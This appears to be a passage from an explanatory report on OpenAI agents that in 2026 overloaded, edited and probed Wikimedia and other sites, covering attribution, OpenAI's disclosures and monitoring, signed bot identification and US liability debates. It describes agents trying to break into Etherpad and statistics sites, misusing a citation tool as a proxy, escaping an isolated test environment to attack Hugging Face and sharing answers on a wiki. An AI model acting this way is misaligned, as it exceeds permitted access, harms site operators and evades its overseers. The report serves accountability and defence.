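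The requests to the Department of Education appear to match a question in DeepSearchQA, Google's public test of web research. The question is which of four US states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students who reported race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–18. Someone who knew where to look would need eight figures, two for each state. The agents made more than 200,000 requests to the site, though some may not have been for this question.

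Many agents were probably working on the same question at once, since AI developers often run a task repeatedly to train or test a model. Agents that shared answers on DseWiki must also have had some questions in common. Many agents working on the same question can put a heavy load on a website, even if one person could answer it with a few clicks.

It is often unclear whether a task was part of training or testing. collusion.wiki does not settle this for DseWiki, while OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that the Australian incidents happened during "internal training and evaluation". One task in the Australian incidents was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions.

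Either way, these agents were looking up a few facts, not collecting training data as many of the crawlers in the Foundation's April 2025 warning were. A correct answer mattered mainly because it earned a good score. A free download of Wikipedia would not replace this traffic if the agents were meant to practise finding things on the live web.

The agents also differed from an assistant that looks something up for a customer, who wants the answer and may follow a link to the source or stop the assistant after noticing it behave oddly. In a test like DeepSearchQA, the people who set the question already have the answer, so the website supplies it again without gaining a reader.

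When the permitted route failed, some agents looked for others, using access or tools that OpenAI had not meant them to have. Cable and colleagues stress that the agents tried to break into sites while doing ordinary research unrelated to hacking. The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, were taking a hacking test, though nobody had told them to attack a real company.

### How outsiders traced the agents to OpenAI

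About half the accounts on DseWiki had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. More than 10,000 of the requests to the Department of Education carried a tag beginning with "oai". These labels are weak evidence on their own, because they are as easy to fake as a user agent. But a hoax would have taken a lot of work and reached very few people, because the labels date from May and June, before the press took any interest in these agents, and DseWiki had almost no readers.

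Network addresses are harder to fake. SiliconANGLE reported that visitors using addresses on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco first appeared on DseWiki on 21 June, browsing as a person would, and that the editing stopped the next day. Agents returned only briefly, on 1 and 2 July. The visits show that people at OpenAI were probably reading the wiki, but they don't show that OpenAI's agents were writing on it. The timing makes the visits persuasive evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, because the company could not have switched off someone else's agents.

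Matching tasks are better evidence of what the agents were doing than of who ran them. Any developer can use DeepSearchQA, so a match with one of its questions does not suggest that OpenAI ran the agents. A match across several obscure sources is stronger evidence of a shared operator. Cable and colleagues found that agents in a web security service's public records sought many of the same datasets as the agents on DseWiki, and that both sets of activity collapsed on the same day. Two unrelated operators would be unlikely to share such unusual interests and stop at the same time.

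That comparison still depends on knowing who ran the agents on DseWiki, which OpenAI later confirmed. Cable and colleagues also found 899 requests to Canada's national library and archives, including some failed attempts to break in. The tactics and timing resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but the case is weaker without a similar link, and the researchers did not confidently attribute the requests to the company.

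The best evidence is in OpenAI's logs, which should record each agent's task and actions. Outsiders cannot search these logs, so they must rely on OpenAI to confirm or reject a match.

### What OpenAI confirmed, and when

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role within about two days of detecting the agents' activity. It was much slower in the other cases. The researchers' report came 75 days after the first visits to DseWiki from OpenAI's network. OpenAI published a long account of the Hugging Face breach during that period, on 26 August, but collusion.wiki points out that the account did not explicitly mention DseWiki.

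OpenAI confirmed the DseWiki incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say in its statement when it had learned of the agents' activity. It also disputed the word "hacking" and said it had not seen the researchers' report before publication, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*.

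The company explained that it had historically treated misalignment, an AI system's failure to follow its developers' intentions, "largely as a research question" to discuss in technical publications. It also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. This may explain why it didn't make a public announcement, but it is a poor reason not to tell a website's owner, who may need to repair damage or check what an agent has seen.

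OpenAI's review found the activity in Australia in mid-August, but the company notified the four affected agencies only between 10 and 24 September. Albanese said the government had learned of the breaches almost three months after they happened (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). OpenAI apologised on 28 September for the access and for its handling of the response.

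By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. According to Zahn, OpenAI sends a notice when an agent has bypassed a site's security controls without permission or affected the availability of the site's services. It also sends one in some doubtful cases, such as when it cannot tell whether data was meant to be public. A notice therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent broke in or saw private information.

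The second criterion would cover a site that agents had merely overloaded, but an overload is difficult to establish from OpenAI's logs alone. They may show that a server returned errors, but not what other traffic it was handling at the time. For an outage like the one in May, investigators would need to compare the agents' requests with the website's records.

OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of logs, working back month by month. The search used about 7,000 processors and cost more than half a million dollars a day. Human investigators examined the cases that OpenAI's AI systems had flagged. The company had found no other breach as serious as the one at Hugging Face, but it expected to send more notices.

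The company also paused training of its latest models in late September, hours after disclosing the incidents on US government sites. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. An earlier pause, after the Hugging Face breach, had lasted two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in August that new monitoring tools were supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff could not rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they had to stop the training run or test.

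It is uncertain how well these measures worked. Cable and colleagues found similar activity as late as 16 September, almost a month after Fortune's report, but did not establish that all of it came from OpenAI. OpenAI was still searching its logs when Wikimedia published its own findings on 5 October.

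## October 2026: what Wikimedia reported and how OpenAI replied

Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, wrote its statement of 5 October 2026, "OpenAI rogue agent activities found on Wikimedia projects". After the reports about other websites, the Foundation had checked whether AI agents had affected its own sites in similar ways. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), which quotes the statement at length, notes that the search focused on OpenAI's agents. The search therefore can't show whether other companies' agents did the same.

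The table summarises what the Foundation reported.

| Where | What the agents did | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia's wikis | Made test edits, almost all in sandboxes, and a few changes to a citation tool's configuration | No edits to pages that general readers see |
| Etherpad | Tried to break in, tried to fetch data from other websites through it, and took notes on their tasks | The attempts failed |
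| APIs, web pages and the Wikidata Query Service | Made millions of API requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries | Possibly a contribution to the outage in May |

The Foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, or that agents had used its systems to coordinate with each other.

### The edits

The Foundation published a list of the edits with its statement, in a file dated 4 October. This makes the edits the easiest findings for outsiders to check, because the wikis keep a public history of every page. The server logs and Etherpad records are not open in the same way.

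The software saves a sandbox edit like any other, and anyone who opens the page can read it. But it doesn't change any article, so ordinary readers would rarely have come across it.

Deckelmann wrote that nobody had sought the approval Wikipedia requires for bots. Making the sandbox edits without approval may not have broken a rule, because the English Wikipedia exempts small tests and other wikis have their own rules. But the exemption is meant for operators who test a bot on purpose, and it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew that its agents were editing Wikimedia's wikis.

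The few edits to the citation tool are more worrying. The Foundation believes the agents were trying to use the tool as a proxy, which fetches data on someone else's behalf. A website contacted through a proxy receives the proxy's address instead of the sender's. If the plan had worked, another site's engineers might have seen unwelcome traffic coming from Wikimedia and blocked Wikimedia.

The Foundation calls these edits "potentially malicious". It can see what an edit changed but has to infer why, and the purpose may have been ordinary. OpenAI's agents tried to break into several statistics sites while answering research questions, so an agent could have tampered with the citation tool to get a fact from a page it couldn't open. That would still be misuse, but it wouldn't require anyone to have planned an attack on Wikimedia.

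Greig and Bot Mutiny both report that the attempts on Etherpad failed, but neither reports whether the changes to the citation tool had any effect. The lack of any known compromise suggests that the changes did little harm, but a tool that fetched a few public web pages for a stranger might not count as compromised.

### Etherpad and the question of coordination

Some agents tried and failed to compromise the Foundation's public Etherpad, the shared notepad it hosts for volunteers. Attempts to use it as a proxy also failed. Other agents only used the notepad to write notes about their tasks.

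The notes were a much milder misuse than the attempted break-in, since Etherpad is meant for taking notes and a few pages of text cost almost nothing to store. They were still misuse because the Foundation offers the service to its community, not to AI companies. The notes mattered to the investigators mainly because agents on DseWiki, the German wiki, had begun with lists of links and gone on to exchange answers.

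An agent might note in a pad that a library holds 40,000 manuscripts. If it comes back an hour later to reread the figure, it is using the pad as memory. If a second agent working on the same question finds the pad and copies the figure, the two are sharing answers, even if neither addresses the other. The Foundation reported that the note-taking "did not appear to turn into coordination".

The wording is suitably cautious, because investigators who know about one group of agents can search for the same names, phrases and habits but are less likely to find agents that behave differently. The list of edits may be incomplete for the same reason. HermeneuticMind, the suspected agent that volunteers had blocked in March, never admitted to being automated, and the list could omit an agent that edited at a human pace and left no familiar phrases.

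The investigation rules out, with reasonable confidence, anything as conspicuous as the activity on DseWiki, where agents made more than 15,000 edits. Wikimedia's volunteers and staff watch their wikis far more closely than anyone was watching DseWiki.

### The traffic

The third finding has the largest numbers, but they are small by Wikimedia's standards. The agents crawled millions of pages, mainly from Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons. If they crawled five million, that would equal about 0.02% of the monthly page views on Wikimedia's sites. A single crawler obeying the robot policy's limit of 20 pages a second could fetch that many in about three days.

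The API requests also ran into the millions. In the spring, the Foundation set a limit of 10,000 requests an hour for a logged-in bot without approval. At that rate, one client would need about three weeks to make five million requests. Many agents could make them much faster without any single agent standing out. About 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised message exchange before the Hugging Face breach. If the same number had each made 4,000 requests to Wikimedia, they would have made 4.8 million in total, and each could have finished in eight hours at the rate the Foundation allows an unidentified address.

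These examples are only illustrations, since neither Greig nor Bot Mutiny reports how many agents were involved or how long the activity lasted. They show that a total in the millions could come from a few programs that ignored the limits or from many that each stayed within them.

The Wikidata Query Service received hundreds of thousands of queries. This is the smallest of the three totals but probably the most important, because a single query can take far more work than serving a page. These queries are also the only part of the traffic directly relevant to the outage in May.

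### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not answer The Record's request for comment but replied to Reuters, whose report Business Standard carried. It said it appreciated Wikimedia's "detailed findings" and was working with the Foundation to analyse the activity. "We'll continue to share relevant information as that work progresses," spokesperson Drew Pusateri said.

Two days after the statement, OpenAI addressed the outage more directly. It told RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, that its continuing investigation had so far not established that its activity had affected Wikimedia's operations in May. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) relays a similar answer reported by the technology site The Verge, in which OpenAI said it had been unable to verify that its bots contributed to the outage.

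In these replies OpenAI neither accepts nor rejects the Foundation's account. It does not deny that its agents edited the wikis or tried to misuse Etherpad. On the outage, it says its own investigation has not established the Foundation's claim, which is weaker than denying it. So soon after the statement, the company could honestly have said little more. It is unclear whether the joint analysis has since produced a result.

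Greig's article ends with a remark that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made to Politico on the day of the statement. Altman argued that people should put up with some harm in return for what AI offers. The remark may partly reflect his general view of such incidents, but nothing in the article suggests that he was responding to Wikimedia.

Januschewsky, an AI consultant, points out that the Foundation found the activity. OpenAI apparently learned from outsiders what its software had been doing. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents. If Wikimedia was not among them, OpenAI's criteria for sending notices may partly explain why. The attempts on Etherpad failed, and OpenAI had not verified any effect on the query service, so it might have had no clear reason to write to the Foundation even if it had found these agents in its logs.

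### How strong is the attribution?

The Foundation expresses varying certainty about OpenAI's involvement. Reuters reported that the Foundation said it could confirm some activity by OpenAI's agents on its platforms. In the detailed findings that Bot Mutiny quotes, the Foundation "believes" that OpenAI operated the agents and says OpenAI "likely" operated the ones that took notes in Etherpad. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Greig describes the evidence for these judgements.

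The Foundation presumably drew the evidence from its own logs, using what researchers had found on other sites to interpret them. In September Reuters reviewed the work of six investigators or groups, three of whom had shared their findings privately with the news agency. Many had identified agents by finding identical strings of data on DseWiki and elsewhere. The Foundation could have run the same kind of search on its wikis and pads.

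With such a search, the attribution is probably strongest for the edits and notes, and weakest for the millions of crawled pages. If an odd phrase in an edit or note also appears on DseWiki, that is good evidence of a connection. A query to the Wikidata Query Service contains less text, but it shows what the sender wanted to know. If several queries were for the same unusual combinations of facts as the tasks on DseWiki, coincidence would be unlikely. A request for an ordinary page shows little beyond the page's address, where the request came from and whatever label the program sent.

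An agent that uses an OpenAI model may have been built and run by someone else. Bryan Jacobs's agent, for example, used Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic did not send it to Wikipedia. A characteristic writing style can suggest which model an agent uses without identifying its operator. To show that OpenAI itself ran an agent, the Foundation would need more evidence, such as requests from OpenAI's own network or a close match with tasks OpenAI is known to have set.

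OpenAI could settle most of this from its logs. Januschewsky is right that the company has not confirmed the attribution. OpenAI has not disputed it either, but that is only weak evidence that the attribution is correct, because a company that is still checking has good reasons to be polite.

Even so, the Foundation is probably right about at least some of the activity. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents looked up facts on public websites in the spring and summer of 2026, and has said that they tend to seek out authoritative sources. It would be surprising if all of them had avoided Wikipedia and Wikidata. The attempts to reach the rest of the web through other people's tools also resemble what the agents did elsewhere. But this evidence doesn't establish how many of the requests came from OpenAI, which matters for assessing its agents' role in the outage.

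### Did the agents contribute to the outage?

Even if the Foundation is right that OpenAI's agents sent the queries, they may not have contributed to the outage. Deckelmann wrote only that the traffic "may have contributed" to it. For the agents to have contributed, they must have been using the query service between 7 and 11 May, with queries heavy enough to make a difference.

The total that the Foundation reported is compatible with either a serious load in May or almost none, depending on when the agents sent the queries. In the earlier example, 300,000 one-minute queries sent during the outage kept about 53 running at any moment. Spread evenly over 200 days, roughly the period in which researchers have found such agents on other sites, the same number would have kept only about one running at a time, and even 900,000 would have kept only about three running.

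Greig and Bot Mutiny give no dates for the queries. Cable and colleagues found related activity on other sites from two months before the outage, so OpenAI's agents could have been using Wikidata when it happened. But agents began editing DseWiki only after the outage. If their use of Wikidata followed the same pattern, most of their queries would have come after the outage.

Januschewsky points out that, by OpenAI's own account, the agents' misbehaviour began in May, the month of the outage, but adds that this proves nothing. That caution is right, because the misbehaviour was by the agents in the Hugging Face case, while the scrapers in May only sent a public service too many demanding queries.

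The query service's history is another reason for doubt. A scraper had overloaded it in January, before the earliest firm date for these agents on other sites, and by April it was having serious incidents about once a week. It could clearly fail without OpenAI's agents. In May the engineers found several scrapers, so the agents could have been one of them, a minor addition to a load that was already too heavy, or not there at all.

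The engineers named no company at the time, which is weak evidence either way because they could restrict a scraper without knowing who ran it. If the Foundation still has the May logs, it could use the features that identified those scrapers to help check whether they match the agents it has since attributed to OpenAI. It could also check whether the agents' queries fell sharply at about 13:50 UTC on 11 May, when the engineers' last restriction ended the outage. Together, these two findings would be strong evidence for the claim.

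OpenAI's logs could show which of its agents queried Wikidata in May. The company did not confirm the link on 7 October, but this is weak evidence against the link, because it was still working backwards through those logs and may not have reached early May.

OpenAI's agents may have contributed to the outage, but so far this is unproven. Neither side has published evidence that the agents caused it.

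### Errors in the coverage

Many news outlets attributed the outage to OpenAI's agents, or came close to doing so. In Turkey, Sabah's *Wikipedia’yı çökerten gizem çözüldü* (2026) said that the mystery was solved and that the Foundation had announced that OpenAI's agents caused the outage. The headline of *Wikimedia denuncia actividad no autorizada de agentes de OpenAI* (2026), from the Spanish agency Europa Press, counts the interruption among the agents' unauthorised activities.

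Smaller changes of wording had a similar effect. Reuters wrote that the disruption "seemed to have been triggered" as the agents crawled pages and sent queries, which is firmer than "may have contributed", though its headline kept the word "possibly". Dunya News used the same story but dropped "possibly" from its headline, *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI's rogue agents 'tied to data service disruption'* (2026). WinFuture's *KI-Agenten außer Kontrolle* (2026) presented the agents' role as probable rather than possible. Holt's headline, *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (2026), was more careful, since a link can be tentative.

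Januschewsky, who is otherwise careful about the uncertainty, dates the outage to 13 May, the date in the title of the incident report. But the service had already recovered on 11 May.

News reports also misdescribed the edits. TechSpot, in *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis*, seems to have taken "not visible to general readers" to mean "private". Sandboxes are open to anyone, so the agents did not need to break in to edit one. Greig wrote that the edits "were not published", which suggests that they were drafts or were blocked, but the agents did publish them, on pages that few readers visit. WinFuture made the opposite mistake and reported changes to wiki entries, as though the agents had rewritten articles.

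Several outlets also wrote that the agents had edited Wikipedia, but the Foundation's phrase was "Wikimedia wikis", which could include Wikidata, Commons or any of its other projects.

*KI-Agenten von OpenAI attackierten Wikipedia* (Schurter, 2026), published on the Swiss news site Watson, opens with the accusation that OpenAI had agents attack the encyclopedia. The Foundation complained that the company had failed to monitor its agents and prevent the risks they posed. That is a serious charge, but the Foundation did not accuse OpenAI of ordering an attack.

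### Old complaints and new demands

Much of the statement repeated points from the Foundation's April 2025 warning. Deckelmann said again that bots had increased bandwidth use by 50% since 2024, and that the people who run websites bear the cost of dealing with them. The complaint about heavy crawling of Commons was also an old one.

The 50% figure shows that the Foundation already had a problem with automated traffic, but it does not measure what OpenAI's agents added, because it dates from long before their known activity. Queries to Wikidata also use little bandwidth, even when they keep a database busy.

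The table compares the two complaints.

| | April 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible | Scrapers in general, with no company named | Agents attributed to OpenAI |
| What they did | Read and downloaded | Read, queried, edited, took notes and tried to misuse tools |
| Main burden on the Foundation | Bandwidth, server load and engineers' time | The same, plus finding out who was responsible and what they had changed |
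| Harm to Wikimedia's service | Less spare capacity for surges such as the one after Carter's death | A possible contribution to a partial outage |

Wikimedia's complaint focused more on the work of investigating than its earlier warnings about crawlers had. Engineers can mostly solve the problem of a crawler fetching too many pages by slowing it down, but when an agent may have edited a page, changed a tool or attacked a service, someone has to check old records for each possibility, even if it turns out that nothing was damaged. Deckelmann wrote of "the difficulty and effort involved", and added that smaller organisations might not understand what had happened to them or have the means to respond. Greig quotes the Foundation's complaint that its employees increasingly have to "clean up the mess left behind by AI agents".

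Deckelmann also warned in the statement that agents might exploit security flaws in a site like Wikipedia or make misleading edits on a large scale, though neither harm occurred. Volunteers had raised the second possibility in February, before TomWikiAssist appeared. The agents in the October statement made nearly all their edits in sandboxes, so they are poor evidence that large-scale misleading edits are about to happen, but they do show that agents can edit a wiki without anyone having asked the community.

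The Foundation made two main demands. AI companies should accept responsibility for monitoring their agents and preventing harm, and "at a minimum", their systems should let non-profit website owners easily identify them and choose how they interact with the sites' services. In November 2025 it had asked AI developers for credit and for payment through Enterprise, neither of which would have addressed an agent that tampers with a citation tool.

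The demand for identification extends the user-agent rule that Wikimedia began enforcing in August 2025. The demand for choice goes further than the existing rate limits, which mostly control how fast a program can read. A site might allow an agent that looks up a fact, limit one that sends complicated queries and refuse one that edits, but it would have to recognise each agent before the agent acts.

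OpenAI's experience with the Hugging Face breach suggests that the first demand is practical. According to Januschewsky, the company did not monitor the models' written reasoning in the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI has said that such monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the attack. The same method might well catch an agent planning to misuse Etherpad.

It would be less useful against an overload, because an agent that sends Wikidata a few hundred queries to answer a research question may look well behaved to anyone reading its reasoning. The harm appears only when a thousand agents do the same thing in the same week, so OpenAI would also have to count the total requests its agents send to each website.

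## October to December 2026: identifying agents and deciding who is liable

In October Wikimedia asked AI companies to make their agents easy to identify and to take responsibility for them. Engineers at the IETF, the internet standards body, were already drafting a way for programs to prove who runs them, and US senators and lawyers were already arguing about who should pay when an agent causes harm.

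### How OpenAI labels its programs

OpenAI publishes a list of the labels its programs send to websites, along with the internet addresses they use. Three labels matter most here:

| Label | What the program does |
|---|---|
| GPTBot | Collects pages that OpenAI may use to train its models |
| OAI-SearchBot | Finds pages to show in ChatGPT's search results |
| ChatGPT-User | Fetches a page when someone's request to ChatGPT calls for it |

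A site's owner can use robots.txt to block GPTBot while allowing OAI-SearchBot. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT-User may not follow robots.txt, because a person starts its requests. IP addresses help expose impostors, because a scraper can identify itself as GPTBot but can't easily send its requests from OpenAI's network.

OpenAI's list describes its crawlers and public products, so an agent in a training run or an internal test has no obvious place on it. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, researchers traced 98.5% of about 17,000 suspected agent edits on the German wiki to addresses on Microsoft Azure, a cloud service where anyone can rent computers. Blocking every address on OpenAI's list would probably have stopped very few of these edits. The researchers also found related traffic from ChatGPT-User, so even a listed label may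 not mean that a customer is waiting for an answer.

OpenAI could give its training agents their own label. It may have had a reason not to, since many sites refuse known bots and agents can't practise on pages they can't open. But Wikimedia wants site owners to be able to refuse bots.

### How a signed request works

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a label that is much harder to fake. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, and Major works for Google. Their draft belongs to a set of IETF proposals known as Web Bot Auth. An online explainer, *Web Bot Auth*, describes the main steps:

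1. The operator creates a pair of matching keys, which are long strings of data. The private key makes signatures, and the operator keeps it secret. The public key can only check them.
2. The operator publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
3. When an agent requests a page, the operator's software signs certain parts of the request with the private key and attaches the signature. Another line in the request tells the site where to find the public key.
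4. The site, or a company that filters traffic for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the site knows which operator's key produced it and can apply its rules for that operator.

If an agent's signature covers the name of the site and expires within minutes, a scraper gains little by copying everything the agent sends, including the signature. The scraper can't make a new signature without the private key. Under Wikimedia's user-agent policy, by contrast, a program can put anyone's email address in its label.

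Signatures could also help with an overload. Suppose 1,200 agents each make 500 requests an hour, the most that Wikimedia's spring limits allowed a program known only by its address. No agent breaks the limit, but together they make 600,000 requests an hour. If they all signed with the same operator's key, Wikimedia could add up their requests and find that the operator was using 60 times the allowance of an unapproved logged-in bot. It could do this at the edge of its network, before any query reached the database.

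### Unsigned agents and borrowed identities

OpenAI was an early adopter. According to natielimelech-en.pages.dev's *web-bot-auth*, a guide to the proposal, the company signs requests from Operator, its web-browsing agent, and Google is experimenting with signatures for its own agent. Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and the hosting company Vercel can check the signatures for websites. The IETF's working group was due to hand over its specifications by 30 April 2026, but Meunier and Major's draft was still with the group on 1 September.

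So OpenAI could sign its agents' requests, but outsiders still had to trace many of its agents through odd phrases and matching tasks. A signature identifies only the traffic that an operator chooses to sign. Websites can't refuse all unsigned requests without shutting out their readers, because ordinary browsers don't sign theirs. A more practical rule would require signatures only for heavy uses, such as sending the Wikidata Query Service more than a few queries a minute. Even that would burden volunteers with small scripts, many of whom had trouble with the much simpler user-agent rule.

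Agents that go through a third party cause another problem. The Foundation believes some tried to use its citation tool as a proxy. If Wikimedia signed the tool's requests and such an attempt worked, the target website would receive an agent's request with a valid Wikimedia signature, which would be more misleading than no signature.

A signature may also identify someone other than the company that built the model. If TomWikiAssist had signed its requests, the key would presumably have belonged to Bryan Jacobs, not Anthropic. That is probably the right result, but it means a site couldn't block every agent built on Claude using signatures alone.

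AI developers could close part of the gap by sending all traffic from training and testing through one gateway that holds the private key and signs each request. The agents would not need to cooperate or know about it. But this works only while the agents stay behind the gateway, and those that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

*Web Bot Auth* (2026), by Prosopo, a company that sells bot protection, adds that a verified agent can still do something the site doesn't want. A stranger can register a new website and create a new key in a few minutes, so a valid signature is no reason to trust an unknown operator. The main benefit for Wikimedia would be that volunteers and engineers would know whom to contact after something went wrong.

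### The Senate hearing

On 30 September, five days before Wikimedia's statement, a subcommittee of the US Senate's homeland security committee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, proposed a rule for the agents' developers: "if you break it, you pay for it." Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

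Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, were preparing the AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley said the bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would apply criminal penalties for hacking to companies and to people who use agents to commit crimes. It is unclear whether the senators have introduced it. Graham wrote on 1 October that they had (*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026), but LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to do so (*US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

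Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that victims could already use several laws, including state rules on negligence and defective products and the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. But he expected years of confusing court decisions and thought a clear statute would be better. He recommended strict liability when an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. He also suggested letting consumers sue AI developers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, when an agent carries out a cyberattack.

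These proposals would not help Wikimedia much. Nobody was hurt when the query service failed in May, and a free database of facts is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. The attempts to break into Etherpad are closer to what the senators had in mind, but they failed and apparently did little damage beyond the cost of investigating them. A rule about reckless design might cover that cost, depending on how Congress defined the harm.

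Most of the other Republicans on the panel were wary of new rules. Joni Ernst argued that if the United States paused, China would not. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. Gallego's reply is persuasive on that point, but the comparison with China is more relevant to a pause in development than to liability. Making a company pay for the damage its agents do raises the cost of careless testing without stopping the company from building anything.

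The White House preferred voluntary commitments. The day before the hearing, AI executives signed a document there declaring each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. President Trump called it "morally binding". Andy Kim, the panel's senior Democrat, wanted more and worried that companies might never report many incidents. A moral commitment gives a website no way to recover its costs, and the website can't ask for compensation if it doesn't know which company's agent was responsible.

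### Two lawsuits over Hugging Face

Also on the day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. According to CNBC, cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), it appears to be the first public case that tries to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its own rogue systems. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit in November. Both suits are before the San Francisco Superior Court and name the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which the foundation controls.

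| | LASST | California |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Legal basis | The state's computer-access law, by way of its Unfair Competition Law | The Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisance |
| Harm alleged | Staff time that LASST had to divert | Danger to the public and misleading statements about safety |
| What it seeks | A ban on unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents, and legal fees | Court-ordered changes, civil penalties, repayments and any profits from the alleged violations |

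LASST has to show that it suffered an injury of its own. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and others about the breach instead of doing their planned work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim has some chance. But OpenAI could reply that briefing people about dangerous technology is LASST's purpose. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, acknowledged that Hugging Face would be the obvious plaintiff, but the company had taken no action. Wikimedia would also have a more direct injury than LASST, because its staff had to search for agents on their own systems.

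Bonta doesn't have that difficulty, since an attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. If he is right, website owners could have learned of only about a third of the incidents from OpenAI's public statements, though the company may have told some affected organisations privately.

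The penalties could be small. California is asking for up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than OpenAI said it was spending each day to search its records. The total could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement, or every person misled, as a separate violation. Even so, an order that changes how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to other websites than the fine.

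### When access is unauthorised

California's computer-access law applies to someone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a system or causes someone else to access it. LASST therefore doesn't have to show that an employee broke into Hugging Face, but it must show knowledge. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff or officers caused the access with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding finding out.

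The best evidence for this, in Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint, is that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, shortly before the attack. OpenAI had also run the tests without the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, but this is weaker evidence because a developer can't measure how well a model hacks if filters block every attempt. The restart is harder to defend, although OpenAI could have known that agents had broken a rule inside the company without knowing that they would attack someone else.

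Most of the activity on Wikimedia's sites would be a weak basis for a hacking case, because anyone may read the articles, query Wikidata or edit a sandbox. In a 2022 dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, a federal appeals court in California doubted that copying public pages counts as access "without authorization" under the federal hacking law. The attempts to break into Etherpad are different because the Foundation never gave anyone permission to do that.

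Terms of use might cover more of the activity. The lower court in the same dispute later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping, so a visit that isn't hacking may still be a breach of contract. Wikimedia's rules require programs to identify themselves and respect its limits. To enforce those rules as a contract, the Foundation would have to show that OpenAI had agreed to them, or at least had fair notice of them. OpenAI could argue that no employee chose to visit the site, but that would be awkward because the company had sent agents to search the web and could easily have read the rules of one of the web's best-known sites.

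The Foundation would also have to prove its losses. It has never published how many hours its staff spend on bots. To claim losses from the May outage, it would first need to show that OpenAI's agents were involved.

*OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* (Ritti, 2026) asks whether a developer is liable when agents copy private code and data and post some of it publicly, as they did with material from Hugging Face. Intellectual property law is less relevant to Wikimedia. Wikipedia's text is free to copy with credit, so Wikimedia's complaint is mainly about the use of its servers and tools.

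### Acts that nobody ordered

The law firm Mishcon de Reya writes that "Nobody told the model to attack Hugging Face." This matters in some areas of law. Ohm pointed out that hacking statutes often require proof of intent and that legislators wrote them for human offenders. An article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, argues that a person who did what the model did would be guilty of a felony. The article fairly criticizes a gap in the law, but it doesn't identify anyone at OpenAI who had the required intent.

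Civil law gives a company less protection. Since 1 January 2026, a California statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. LASST relies heavily on this statute. But it removes only that defence, so a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, including knowledge where the law requires it.

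Much may therefore depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen. In *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Huo (2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit". Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026).

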